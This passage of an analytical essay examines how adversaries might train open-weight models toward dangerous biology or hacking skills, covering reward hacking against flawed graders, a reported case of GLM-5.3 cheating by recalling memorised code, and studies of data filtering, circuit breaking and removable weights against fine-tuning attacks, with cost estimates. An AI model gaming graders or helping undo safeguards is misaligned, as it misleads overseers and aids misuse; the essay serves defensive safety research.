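| Computer security in a simulation | A program looks for a known result | It can't distinguish skill from memory |
| Open questions in medicine or science | A language model applies a marking scheme | It rewards answers that only seem complete |
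| Laboratory work | Someone runs an experiment | Each check is slow and expensive |

Software can grade many computer-security tasks, as it did in OpenAI's contest challenges, but a model trained on them may not learn what its trainer wanted. The security company Irregular tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on public code to which the company had added flaws. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. RL on such tasks could strengthen the model's tendency to compare code with a remembered original, which would be useless on unfamiliar code.

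In Irregular's other tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. Without hints, gpt-oss had scored zero on all of OpenAI's simulated networks, but the tests differ, so the results are not directly comparable. Further RL could reinforce GLM-5.3's occasional successes.

Biology is much harder to grade. Kourabi and Patel write that a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, and that many take days. If each of the 80,000 rollouts in the accounting example needed a $500 experiment, grading alone would cost $40 million, hundreds of times as much as the computing. A company could instead test only a small share of the model's proposals, but the model would then have far fewer scores to learn from.

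The difficulty lies more in laboratory work than in science as a whole. A program can often check a scientific task well if the task ends in a calculation. Rajan had an agent try to cheat on 61 such tasks, and it failed on all of them, though a different kind of check found some gaps in the graders.

Most biology training for language models therefore uses written questions, which are cheap to grade but easier to answer without understanding. Reflection removed science questions with only a few possible answers because a model can learn to guess from them. It also found that few questions from public science forums were usable without rewriting, since most had no agreed answer. Its final collection of mathematics and science tasks was 65% mathematics and 4% biology.

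A good written answer is only indirect evidence of practical ability. For example, an explanation of why a bread recipe failed may be clear, detailed and wrong, and only baking another loaf would reveal the error. A language model grading the explanation can compare it with what experts have written, but can't test it by baking.

### How a bad grader defeats its owner

How much a flawed grader harms an adversary's training depends on the kind of mistake it makes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of this problem and found that random mistakes mostly slow learning down. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and *b* the share of right answers that it rejects. If the mistakes are random, the strength of the learning signal is roughly

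$$J = 1 - a - b$$

A grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones leaves 70% of the signal. If the two error rates add up to 100%, the grader is no better than chance, and if they add up to more, training pushes the model toward wrong answers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But another model broke down when they reversed only 30%.

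Grading mistakes that the model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. Suppose that two of eight rollouts on a tax form get full marks, one because it is right and one because it contains a phrase that fools the grader. Both receive the same advantage, but training soon favours the phrase because it works on every form, while a correct calculation works on only one. In an arithmetic experiment, a model trained with a grader that accepted any answer containing the word "python" got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound grader. In another study, 94% of a model's answers shrank to the words "Thought Process:", which its grader accepted.

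Such failures are easy to notice, but errors in long written answers can stay hidden. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a language model grading each answer against a list of points. They used a weak grader in some runs and a strong one in others. Three leading models from different companies, none of them used in the training, then graded the same answers.

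Under the weak grader, the training score kept rising while the independent score levelled off. The team looked at the points for which the model had just begun to receive credit. In medicine, all three judges rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. Typically, the grader had given credit for an answer that covered only part of a point or only mentioned the right topic. On a separate medical test, the model lost a quarter of its improvement in the second half of training.

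The strong grader, gpt-oss-120b, reduced these errors, but the judges still rejected 15–28% of the new credits. When the judges compared whole answers without the list of points, they preferred the model's answers from before RL, because its answers after training were more complete but less accurate. The judges were also language models, so their verdicts are not proof, but they agreed with human markers about as often as human markers agree with one another.

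An adversary in this position would see the score rise and might believe the training had worked. To check, they would need an expert or an experiment, the same expenses a cheap grader was meant to avoid. A novice would be especially likely to miss the problem, because judging the results takes much the same expertise as it took to assemble OpenAI's biology training material.

A flawed grader doesn't always spoil the training, however. In one programming study that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete tests inflated the training score by about eight points but made almost no difference to accuracy on new problems. Checking whether a flawed grader has done harm is also cheap in programming, since anyone can write more tests and run the finished model on them.

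### Tasks and computing side by side

The accounting example represents a small project. For a large one, the table uses either Mechanize's forecast of $2,400 of computing per task or the estimate for Beam. It prices commissioned tasks at $200–$2,000 and model-written ones at the rates Luo and colleagues found. The last row is hypothetical, since Reflection mixed tasks from several sources and did not publish what they cost.

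| Project | Number of tasks | Cost of tasks | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, commissioned tasks | 1,000 | $200,000–$2 million | $4,000–$60,000 |
| Small, model-written tasks | 1,000 | $5,000–$28,000 | $4,000–$60,000 |
| Large, commissioned tasks, Mechanize's forecast | 10,000 | $2–20 million | $24 million |
| Large, model-written tasks, Beam's scale | 1 million | $5–28 million | $35 million |

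A small actor who commissions tasks spends at least three times as much on them as on computing, and possibly hundreds of times as much. If models write the tasks, the two costs are close. For a large actor, computing is usually the bigger expense, because long rollouts and repeated runs increase the computing used per task. Barber and Denain's company-wide figures are consistent with this. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's projected computing budget for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion. A large actor who bought every task would be an exception. A million tasks at market prices would have cost Reflection at least $200 million, several times its estimated computing bill.

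The figures for model-written tasks leave out some costs. Luo and colleagues counted only the tokens used by the model that wrote the tasks, and that model needed five to ten drafts to produce a usable one. Six trial attempts at each draft, at 50,000 tokens an attempt, would add between $1.50 and $45 per usable task. The table also omits the salaries of the people who design the process and look for faults in it. In a small project, a few months of one engineer's time could easily cost more than the tasks and the computing combined.

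The commissioned prices also apply only if a supplier will take the order. A company can openly order accounting tasks, but an adversary who ordered tasks in a dangerous subject would reveal their purpose to the supplier's experts, the people best able to recognise it. Having a model write the tasks avoids that exposure, but the adversary then has to judge without those experts whether the graders reward correct answers.

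## Knowledge left out of pretraining and how long it stays out

An adversary can teach a model missing facts by training it on documents, without tasks or graders. The model learns the documents' contents by predicting their text, whereas a pass-or-fail rollout in RL provides at most one bit of information. A developer that filters documents out of pretraining therefore relies on outsiders finding it hard to put them back.

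In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues measured how hard it is to teach a model biology knowledge that was left out of its pretraining. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They then tried to teach the filtered models what the filtering had removed.

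### A word list and a classifier

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialist material. Filtering changed the text a model trained on but not the amount.

The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms that another language model had compiled from about 15,000 papers on sensitive biology. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which ones to remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that this classifier caught 98% of the relevant documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

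The team's "strong" filter used only the word list. This made it stricter, because without the classifier it also removed harmless documents that happened to contain two of the terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the first part of training and 9.36% in the last part. The "weak" filter was the same in the first part but added the classifier in the last part, where it removed 4.96%.

Filtering took little compute. Even when the team ran both stages on all the text, the work took a day and a half on 80 H100s and used 0.83% of the compute needed to train one model.

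### What the filtered models no longer knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public proxy benchmark of multiple-choice biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so the team used two subsets that are harder to game. The first contains the 868 questions left after the team removed any that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second contains 1,076 questions for which the model never sees the options together. For these, the team measured the probability the model assigned to each answer.

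| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU, questions on 57 school and professional subjects | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The strong filter reduced the model's score to chance when it could not compare the options. Both filtered models still scored about ten points above chance when they could compare them. They may have kept some knowledge of the subject or become good at eliminating unlikely options. Their general scores hardly changed.

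Two features of the experiment may make filtering look better or worse than it would in practice. The list of terms came from the same papers the benchmark's makers used to write the questions, so the filter suited the test unusually well. A developer who has to guess which knowledge is dangerous would probably miss more of it. The unfiltered model's score also had little room to fall. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the models passed 50% on the full benchmark. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 83.2% for Qwen3.5, a recent open-weight model with 35 billion weights.

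### Ten thousand steps of further training

The team next acted as the adversary and trained the models on the collection of biology papers. The longest runs lasted 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens, or two passes through 24,453 papers. Two runs changed all the weights and two used LoRA. The benchmark's questions came partly from these papers, so they were about as relevant as training text could be.

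Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred training steps. O'Brien and colleagues write that models pretrained on filtered data resisted for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the other safeguards they tested. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe the same experiment less favourably in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, writing that training on 305 million tokens recovers the lost performance. The two accounts are compatible if the filtered models caught up with the unfiltered one only near the end of those 10,000 steps.

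The strong filter had lowered the models' scores only modestly, by about 8 points on one biology test and 12 on the other. On a test of 868 questions, chance can move a score by about three points either way, so it is hard to tell a model that has regained most of the missing knowledge from one that has regained all of it.

The attack was also small, using 305 million tokens, or 0.055% of each model's pretraining tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, or 34 chip-hours. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for all four runs and estimate that one full run cost about $50, assuming $5 per chip-hour. If each run instead took 34 chip-hours, it would cost $170 at that rate. Either way, running both stages of the filter on all the text took at least 15 times as much computing as one attack.

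The experiment therefore shows that filtering can delay a modest effort to restore the knowledge, but it doesn't show that the knowledge stays out permanently. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps of further training can run thousands more for very little money. They expect good text to be harder to obtain. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and they think an adversary might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and hire experts. That estimate is loose, because the $200,000 also paid for test questions and material on other subjects.

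The team did not try RL, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether RL could make a filtered model better at searching for the missing facts. The team's models would have been poor candidates for RL because they had not learned to follow instructions or use tools.

Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another project, whose developers had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and found the filtered versions were not consistently harder to retrain. They suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which appear in only a small share of documents, but not on tendencies such as rudeness, which don't require specific knowledge.

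### Giving the model the missing document

A model that never learned a fact in pretraining can still use it when the prompt supplies it. To test in-context retrieval, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert who had not seen the summary and trivial for one who had. The filtered models answered questions both from memory and with the summaries provided. They did well when they had the summaries, as did the unfiltered model.

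This retrieval was easy because the answer was always in one short passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could look up such an answer without a model. A model would help more if it could find the right documents among thousands and combine them. The filtered models were too simple for that, but OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to browse the web.

Circuit breaking works against this kind of attack. As a model reads, each token produces a pattern of numbers in every layer, which later layers use to interpret the text. Circuit breaking uses LoRA to train the model so that text on a chosen topic produces patterns unrelated to the original ones, while other text produces almost the same patterns as before. The model then has trouble using a passage on that topic, even when the passage contains the answer. In the test with summaries, models with circuit breaking mostly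 failed to answer.

Circuit breaking and filtering have opposite weaknesses. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, with no special biology content, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change. Using both defences on one model made it more resistant to several other attacks, including one that gave the model solved examples before each question.

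No model withstood further training combined with retrieval, probably because the training undoes circuit breaking and the retrieved document then supplies the knowledge that filtering removed. Anyone who has the weights can do both, so combining the two defences adds less protection than their separate results suggest.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in the other, and added the rewritten papers to the last part of training. The models then seemed slightly slower to learn the real facts, but the team found no convincing advantage over filtering alone. Training on the false papers often raised the biology scores, perhaps because it made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

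### Why gpt-oss lost so little

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict these results. The company removed hazardous documents with a filter it had already used for GPT-4o, and it also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test the effect of this cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without the same cut that had similar scores on general science and mathematics tests. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing and gave both models the biology tests. The scores of gpt-oss were about in line with its general ability, although the researchers had expected o4-mini to do better.

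The simplest explanation is that the remaining half of the dataset is still large. If a fact appears in a hundred documents, removing a random half of the dataset leaves about fifty of them, and a model can learn a fact from fifty documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, which would have left far fewer copies of each fact.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating the effect of incomplete filtering. They trained models with 800 million weights and tried to keep out four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. In one version, only half the training data had labels, so the filter missed about half of the restricted text. Although the filter removed the other half, the model predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training.

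Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish ones. The filter's effect shrank quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through.

Partial filtering therefore probably explains much of the difference, but the two projects also used different tests. Several of OpenAI's biology tests require a model to find a mistake in a laboratory procedure, which depends on reasoning as well as memory, and gpt-oss had far more training in reasoning than the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Comparing o4-mini with gpt-oss is also a weak experiment, because the two may differ in ways that matter for biology but are unrelated to the halved datasets. Training two copies of gpt-oss that differed only in their biology data would settle the question, but it would cost millions of dollars.

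Wallace and colleagues cautiously conclude that the halving brought no easy gain in safety, but that an adversary may also gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology text. The point about adversaries is reasonable for the kinds of text the model was already trained on in quantity. It is less convincing for the documents that the hazard filter removed, because the comparison with o4-mini was about the halving and gives little evidence about those documents.

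### Filtering words instead of documents

A developer who filters whole documents must either discard a long news article that contains two sentences about a disease or leave those sentences in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, flagged individual tokens instead. In the milder version of their method, the model still reads the flagged tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the stricter version, a blank marker replaces them.

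Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with the strict token filter predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, both kinds of filtered model scored close to chance.

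The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size, and Roland and colleagues found the same trend up to 5 billion weights. They suggest that small models learn mostly general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones also learn the details of a subject, which they can get only from text on that subject. If so, filtering should remove more from a large model than we would expect from results on small ones.

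The filtered models were much easier to retrain than the figure of 7,000 might suggest. Rathi and Radford trained them on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had undergone unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a model after pretraining. At the largest size, the filtered models needed this many times as much text as the unlearned one:

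| Kind of filtering | Text needed, compared with unlearning |
|---|---|
| Whole documents | 1.5 times |
| Tokens, milder version | 3 times |
| Tokens, stricter version | 13 times |

The two measurements cover different kinds of learning. The figure of 7,000 is for learning from ordinary web text, only a small part of which is medical. But an adversary can use medical text alone and start with a model that already understands English.

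Whole-document filtering, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used, lasted only 1.5 times as long as unlearning in this experiment. O'Brien and colleagues had found a more than tenfold advantage over the safeguards they tested. The two studies compared filtering with different safeguards, and one measured text prediction while the other measured answers to questions. Both found an advantage for filtering over later safeguards, but its size depends heavily on the comparison.

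Token filtering also needs a classifier to identify which tokens to filter. Rathi and Radford found that labelling errors weaken the filter considerably. A developer can compensate by marking more tokens, including doubtful ones, but the model then loses some harmless knowledge.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be removed

Developers can also cope with labelling errors by letting the model learn the dangerous subject, but only in weights that they delete before release. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of each layer for these weights. When the model trained on text labelled as biology, only the reserved weights changed. When it trained on text labelled as something else, the program switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.

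Unlabelled text on the restricted subject tended to change the reserved weights too, because those weights already handled that subject. In the experiment with children's stories, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the team deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on about 1 million tokens of Spanish.

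The team then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed the weights that held its biology knowledge. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology articles to match an unfiltered model, while a model put through unlearning needed 13 million. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well needed 92 million. Removing weights therefore kept biology out for about as long as filtering did. It also preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the broader filter, though training took about 5% more computing.

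Roland and colleagues built a separate removable module for each of several subjects into one model. A company that hosts such a model can switch on the virology module for a trusted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else, and a company that publishes the weights can delete it first. When half the labels were missing, this method kept restricted knowledge out much better than filtering did. The modular model predicted restricted text only as well as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through its training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. The team tested durability with only about half a million tokens of further training per subject. They call this a limited adversary and expect that much more data would restore some of the knowledge.

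Both methods have to be in place from the start of pretraining. Jin and colleagues tried to move the knowledge after pretraining, in mixture-of-experts models. They added new experts to a finished model, trained it so that hazardous knowledge moved into those experts, and then removed them. On Qwen3.5, this lowered the full WMDP-Bio score by 48 points and changed the MMLU score by less than three.

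After 250 million more tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the model's biology score had risen only from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the best unlearned model's score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. This result gives little indication of how long the removal would last against an adversary who trained on biology text, because the procedure that Jin and colleagues describe puts the removable experts back during fine-tuning and takes them out again afterwards. That suits a developer who wants to finish training a model before releasing it, but an outsider who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so whatever the model learns goes into weights that are not removed.

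### Protein models that regained what they had missed

Some biology models learn from sequences much as language models learn from text. A protein language model, for example, trains on strings of letters that represent the building blocks of proteins. Developers of such models have filtered out data on viruses, and further training of the DNA model Evo 2 improved its performance on viruses that its developers had excluded. But as Maiwald and colleagues observe, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so nobody can say how much of the lost performance the further training restored.

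Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their broadest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data. It made the models worse at three kinds of prediction about viral proteins and hardly affected performance on other proteins. As in the language models, the loss grew with model size. It was also uneven across viruses, and one family accounted for about three quarters of one measured loss in the largest model.

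Training on the withheld sequences then restored nearly all of what the models had lost. Even for the largest model, full recovery on the most demanding measure took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. The restored model also behaved like the unfiltered one when the team trained both further on laboratory measurements, so the recovery was not limited to one test. Restoring the model slightly reduced its accuracy on other proteins.

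These tests measure how well a model predicts properties of viral proteins, not whether it could help someone cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each version once and used a single model design. Their study is still the clearest evidence here that further training can bring back what a filter removed, because they had unfiltered versions to compare with.

Putting the three measurements of recovery side by side helps to show how small the attack in *Deep Ignorance* was:

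| Study | Model | Further training on the missing subject | Share of pretraining tokens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion weights | 305 million tokens | 0.055% | Resisted throughout, or recovered by the end, depending on the account |
| Shilov and colleagues | Language, 254 million weights | 85–92 million tokens | 2.3–2.5% | Level with the unfiltered model |
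| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 3 billion weights | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | Up to 0.4% | Level with the unfiltered model |

If the 6.9-billion-weight model needed between 0.4% and 2.5% of its pretraining tokens to recover fully, an adversary would have to train it on roughly 2 to 14 billion tokens. At the original attack's cost per token, that would cost between a few hundred dollars and $8,000. The estimate is crude because it mixes kinds of model and measures of success. Rathi and Radford also found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up. But even $8,000 is small compared with a serious adversary's budget.

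Finding that much text could be harder. The papers used in *Deep Ignorance* contain only about 150 million distinct tokens, so an adversary who needed billions would have to find many times more material on the same subject or repeat the same papers many times. Shilov and colleagues' model caught up after training on about 60% as much biology text as the narrower filter had removed, which suggests that an adversary may need a good part of the removed text, not just a few key documents.

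Most of the sequences relevant to protein models are already public, but Maiwald and colleagues see some promise in restricting access to the most sensitive data. This is because their models learned little about a family of viruses from data on other families, so an adversary who could not obtain one family's sequences would have trouble substituting others. The same approach could work for language models only if the important facts were missing from the open scientific literature, since an adversary or a model with a search tool could find them there.

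## Unrewarded skills and missing knowledge compared

Someone who wants to restore filtered knowledge to a model needs documents to train it on, but to add a skill by RL they need to have the model practise it. Drawing up timetables for a small railway is a harmless example of how the two jobs differ for the same person.

Suppose a developer trains two models. Model A's pretraining data included a railway's rulebook and thousands of pages about timetabling. It can state how many minutes must separate two trains at a junction and which platforms are long enough for an express. The developer then used RL on mathematics and programming but never rewarded timetabling. When asked for a full day's timetable with 40 trains, Model A usually puts two of them on the same piece of track at the same time. Model B had the same training, except that a filter first removed every document about the railway.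 It plans as well as Model A but never learned the railway's rules. The developer publishes both sets of weights, and an outsider who wants good timetables downloads them.

### Practice for Model A, documents for Model B

The outsider has to find out what is wrong with Model A before paying to fix it. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes measuring how often a model solves the whole task over many attempts, and how well it carries out each step separately. For a timetable, the steps might be recalling a rule, finding a free platform and moving a train out of another's way. A model that sometimes completes the whole task needs only plain RL to make its successes more common. A model that can do every step but never the whole task has trouble combining them. A model that fails at the steps themselves probably needs more teaching before RL can help. Qu warns, however, that a badly chosen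 test can make a model look worse than it is.

If some of Model A's timetables work, the outsider needs practice tasks, each with a list of trains and stations, and a grader, which is a program that checks the timetables for conflicts. Nobody has to write a correct timetable, but the grader must include the railway's rules, so the outsider needs to know them even though Model A has already learned them. Model A could help write the grader, but the outsider would then be relying on it to reproduce the rules correctly.

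If none of the timetables work, more practice may not help. In Qu's experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some versions performed every step reliably but did not improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reinforce. After a little training on how the steps fit together, RL brought large gains. The outsider could therefore write a few complete timetables for Model A to imitate, or begin with three trains instead of 40.

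An adversary needs to train Model B on the documents that the filter removed, which is simpler than RL. This mainly takes expertise in finding the right documents and recognising any that are wrong or out of date. Even so, Maiwald and colleagues note that some actors may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model at all.

Once Model B has learned the rules, it is roughly where Model A began, and it will probably make the same mistakes in a full timetable. An outsider who only wants answers about the rules can stop there, but one who wants timetables also has to give the model practice at making them.

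| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What the model lacks | Practice at making whole timetables | The railway's rules |
| What the outsider supplies | Practice tasks and a grader | The missing documents |
| Training method | RL, with some worked examples beforehand if every attempt fails | Training on the text of the documents, followed by RL if the goal is timetables |
| Expertise needed | Running RL and writing a grader that is hard to fool | Ordinary fine-tuning and judging which documents to trust |
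| How the outsider knows it has worked | New timetables pass a separate check that the training did not use | The model answers new questions about the rules and applies them to unfamiliar cases |
| Alternative to training | Make many attempts and keep one that passes | Give the model the rulebook with each request |

Model B is easier to check because the outsider can take both the questions and the answers from the documents. A high score for Model A could mean that it has learned to make timetables or that it has found a flaw in the grader.

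### Whether missing knowledge stays missing

*Position* (2026), which argues that methods for controlling language models could also serve censors, states that a model can't produce information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the user's prompt supplies it. An adversary can use either exception, so whether filtered knowledge is permanently missing depends on the adversary's method.

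RL alone leaves most of the gap, though it can teach Model B a rule that is easy to guess, such as how many minutes must separate two trains. RL may also bring back facts that the filter only partly removed. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used RL to improve models' recall of general facts, rewarding short answers only for being correct. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the accuracy of one model with 7 billion weights rose from 21.4% to 34.1%. The team had removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the RL training data, so the model could not have learned the answers there. They concluded that RL had made the model better at recalling facts it already held weakly.

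Before training, the team sampled 128 answers to each test question. Of the questions the model first answered wrongly, RL corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6–13% of those with none. A model can contain a fact that never appears in 128 samples. RL brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a harder set on which the models initially scored only about 4–5%.

These models had ordinary pretraining, and nobody appears to have tried the same experiment on a model pretrained on filtered data. But if a filter misses a few copies of a fact, the model may remember the fact weakly, and a test before release could count that knowledge as missing. A developer who wants to know whether the filter worked should therefore test the model both before and after some RL.

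Training on documents supplies the missing knowledge if the outsider has enough of the right text. With the protein models, this took less than $80 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues attach the same condition to their low estimate for undoing the filtering of the biology models, noting that having a suitable dataset "may not always be the case". How long Model B goes without the missing knowledge depends mainly on whether the outsider can obtain the railway's documents.

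Retrieval supplies the missing knowledge for any question that a single passage answers. When the answer is spread across many documents, the model also needs skill at searching, which RL can improve. *KARL* (2026) trained an open-weight model, GLM 4.5 Air, for such tasks. After three rounds of training, the model scored as well in a single attempt as the original model did in its best of eight, and its best of two scored higher than the original's best of 16.

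*KARL* presents this as evidence that RL taught the model something new. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that, since base models in the mathematics experiments often needed hundreds of attempts to catch up. The practical gain is large either way. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a model needs new information, tools or learning processes to produce behaviour it otherwise could not reach. A search tool provides some of what Model B is missing.

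### What reward design still does after release

Even if anyone can add rewards later, the developer's choice of rewards still matters to most people who download a model, because they will never train it. Someone who runs Model A at home gets bad timetables, though a team with RL software could train the same weights to make better ones.

However, one skilled person can do the training and share the result with unskilled users. Casper and colleagues cite research that found thousands of versions of open-weight models with their safeguards disabled, as well as versions fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. Leaving a skill unrewarded therefore protects against unskilled users only until somebody trains the skill into the model and publishes the new weights.

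How much that protection helps depends on who the attacker is. In biology, OpenAI's High level covers meaningful help to novices, who are unlikely to run RL themselves. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to scale up their operations. These attackers are much more likely to know how to train a model or have the money to hire someone who does.

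For people who do train the model, the developer's rewards affect how much training they need. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika et al., 2026) studied how a model's starting habits affect later RL, using a puzzle game in which a player opens a chest with a key or a hammer. The key usually works, but after it has failed twice, the hammer is the better choice. The team trained very small models from scratch on 9 million written games, so they could control how often the models saw a player switch to the hammer in time.

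When one in 23 of the decisions after two failures showed the switch, RL with small groups of rollouts taught it in nine runs out of ten. When the proportion was one in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs learned it. RL made the switch even rarer in those runs, because the key went on earning rewards. The team could predict which runs would succeed from the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch:

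$$S = M\big(1 - (1-p)^K\big)$$

*M* is the number of groups in the run, *K* is the number of rollouts in each group, and *p* is the chance that one rollout switches and wins. The formula assumes the same *p* for every problem, but the team calculated it for each problem and added up the results. About half the runs succeeded when *S* was 35, and about nine in ten succeeded when it was 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in one of every 232 decisions.

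The same calculation gives a rough price for Model A. If one timetable in a thousand works and each group has 16 rollouts, reaching 35 successful groups takes about 35,000 rollouts. If one in a million works, it takes about 35 million. At 50,000 tokens per rollout and $1 per million tokens, the cost rises from about $1,800 to about $1.8 million. These figures are not forecasts, because the threshold of 35 comes from tiny models and changes with the training method. A developer who makes successful timetables rarer makes plain RL more expensive, though an outsider could reduce the larger cost with easier tasks or worked examples.

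Leaving timetabling out of the rewards may not make success that rare, because RL on other tasks can teach the same skill. In the puzzle experiments, most runs learned to switch to the alternative tool for all nine tested obstacles or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other obstacles to try something else when the usual tool failed. Model A might likewise learn much of timetabling from rewards for planning delivery routes and staff rotas.

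The puzzles were nearly identical in form, so they don't show how far a skill carries over between less similar tasks, such as programming and hacking. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is more relevant. In that test, RL on hacking contests added almost nothing to a model already trained in coding and tool use. The ordinary training may have supplied most of the skill, so that leaving out hacking exercises withheld very little, or the RL may have used too few exercises to make a difference.

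A developer can't judge what it has withheld by looking at the list of tasks it left out. Withholding coding and tool use altogether would make the model less useful to nearly everyone, so few developers are likely to do it.

### Why biology and computer security differ

The railway's rules are easy to filter out because few other subjects depend on them. Some specialised biology is similarly easy to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering hardly changed general test scores. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medical tokens, scores fell slightly in biology, the closest subject, but not in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects.

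Maiwald and colleagues measured how much protein models improved at predicting the effects of mutations as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones for non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins. This result is close to what a developer would want from a filter, though it covers only one kind of prediction.

O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't cover. They also used an existing benchmark as their target, so they did not have to decide which biology is too dangerous to include. A developer has to make that decision itself, and the more broadly it defines dangerous biology, the more harmless knowledge it removes.

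Computer security is harder to filter because attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which discusses giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, pairs the abilities attackers need with similar ones defenders need. Attackers gather information about a target, while defenders monitor their own systems and the threats to them. Both write specialised software. To find attackers, defenders need to know how they hide.

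Ordinary programming depends on this knowledge too. A page that explains how a common mistake lets intruders into a program also teaches programmers to avoid it. A model trained without such pages would probably write less secure code. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem for the field whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive security. Developers could remove all text about security, but that would remove the defensive knowledge as well.

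Both safeguards are more promising in biology than in security. In security, the developer has trouble removing the knowledge, and an adversary can use software to grade the skill. In biology, a filter can remove specialised facts with little measured downside, and even an adversary who restores them with documents will find it hard to reward skill at the laboratory bench.

### What filtering costs legitimate researchers

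A filter removes knowledge for every user, including doctors and scientists. Rathi and Radford asked their models common health questions and had another language model judge the answers. Token filtering made the answers about ten times less correct. Many were nonsense, but some were fluent and false, which is worse for a user who can't tell that they're false.

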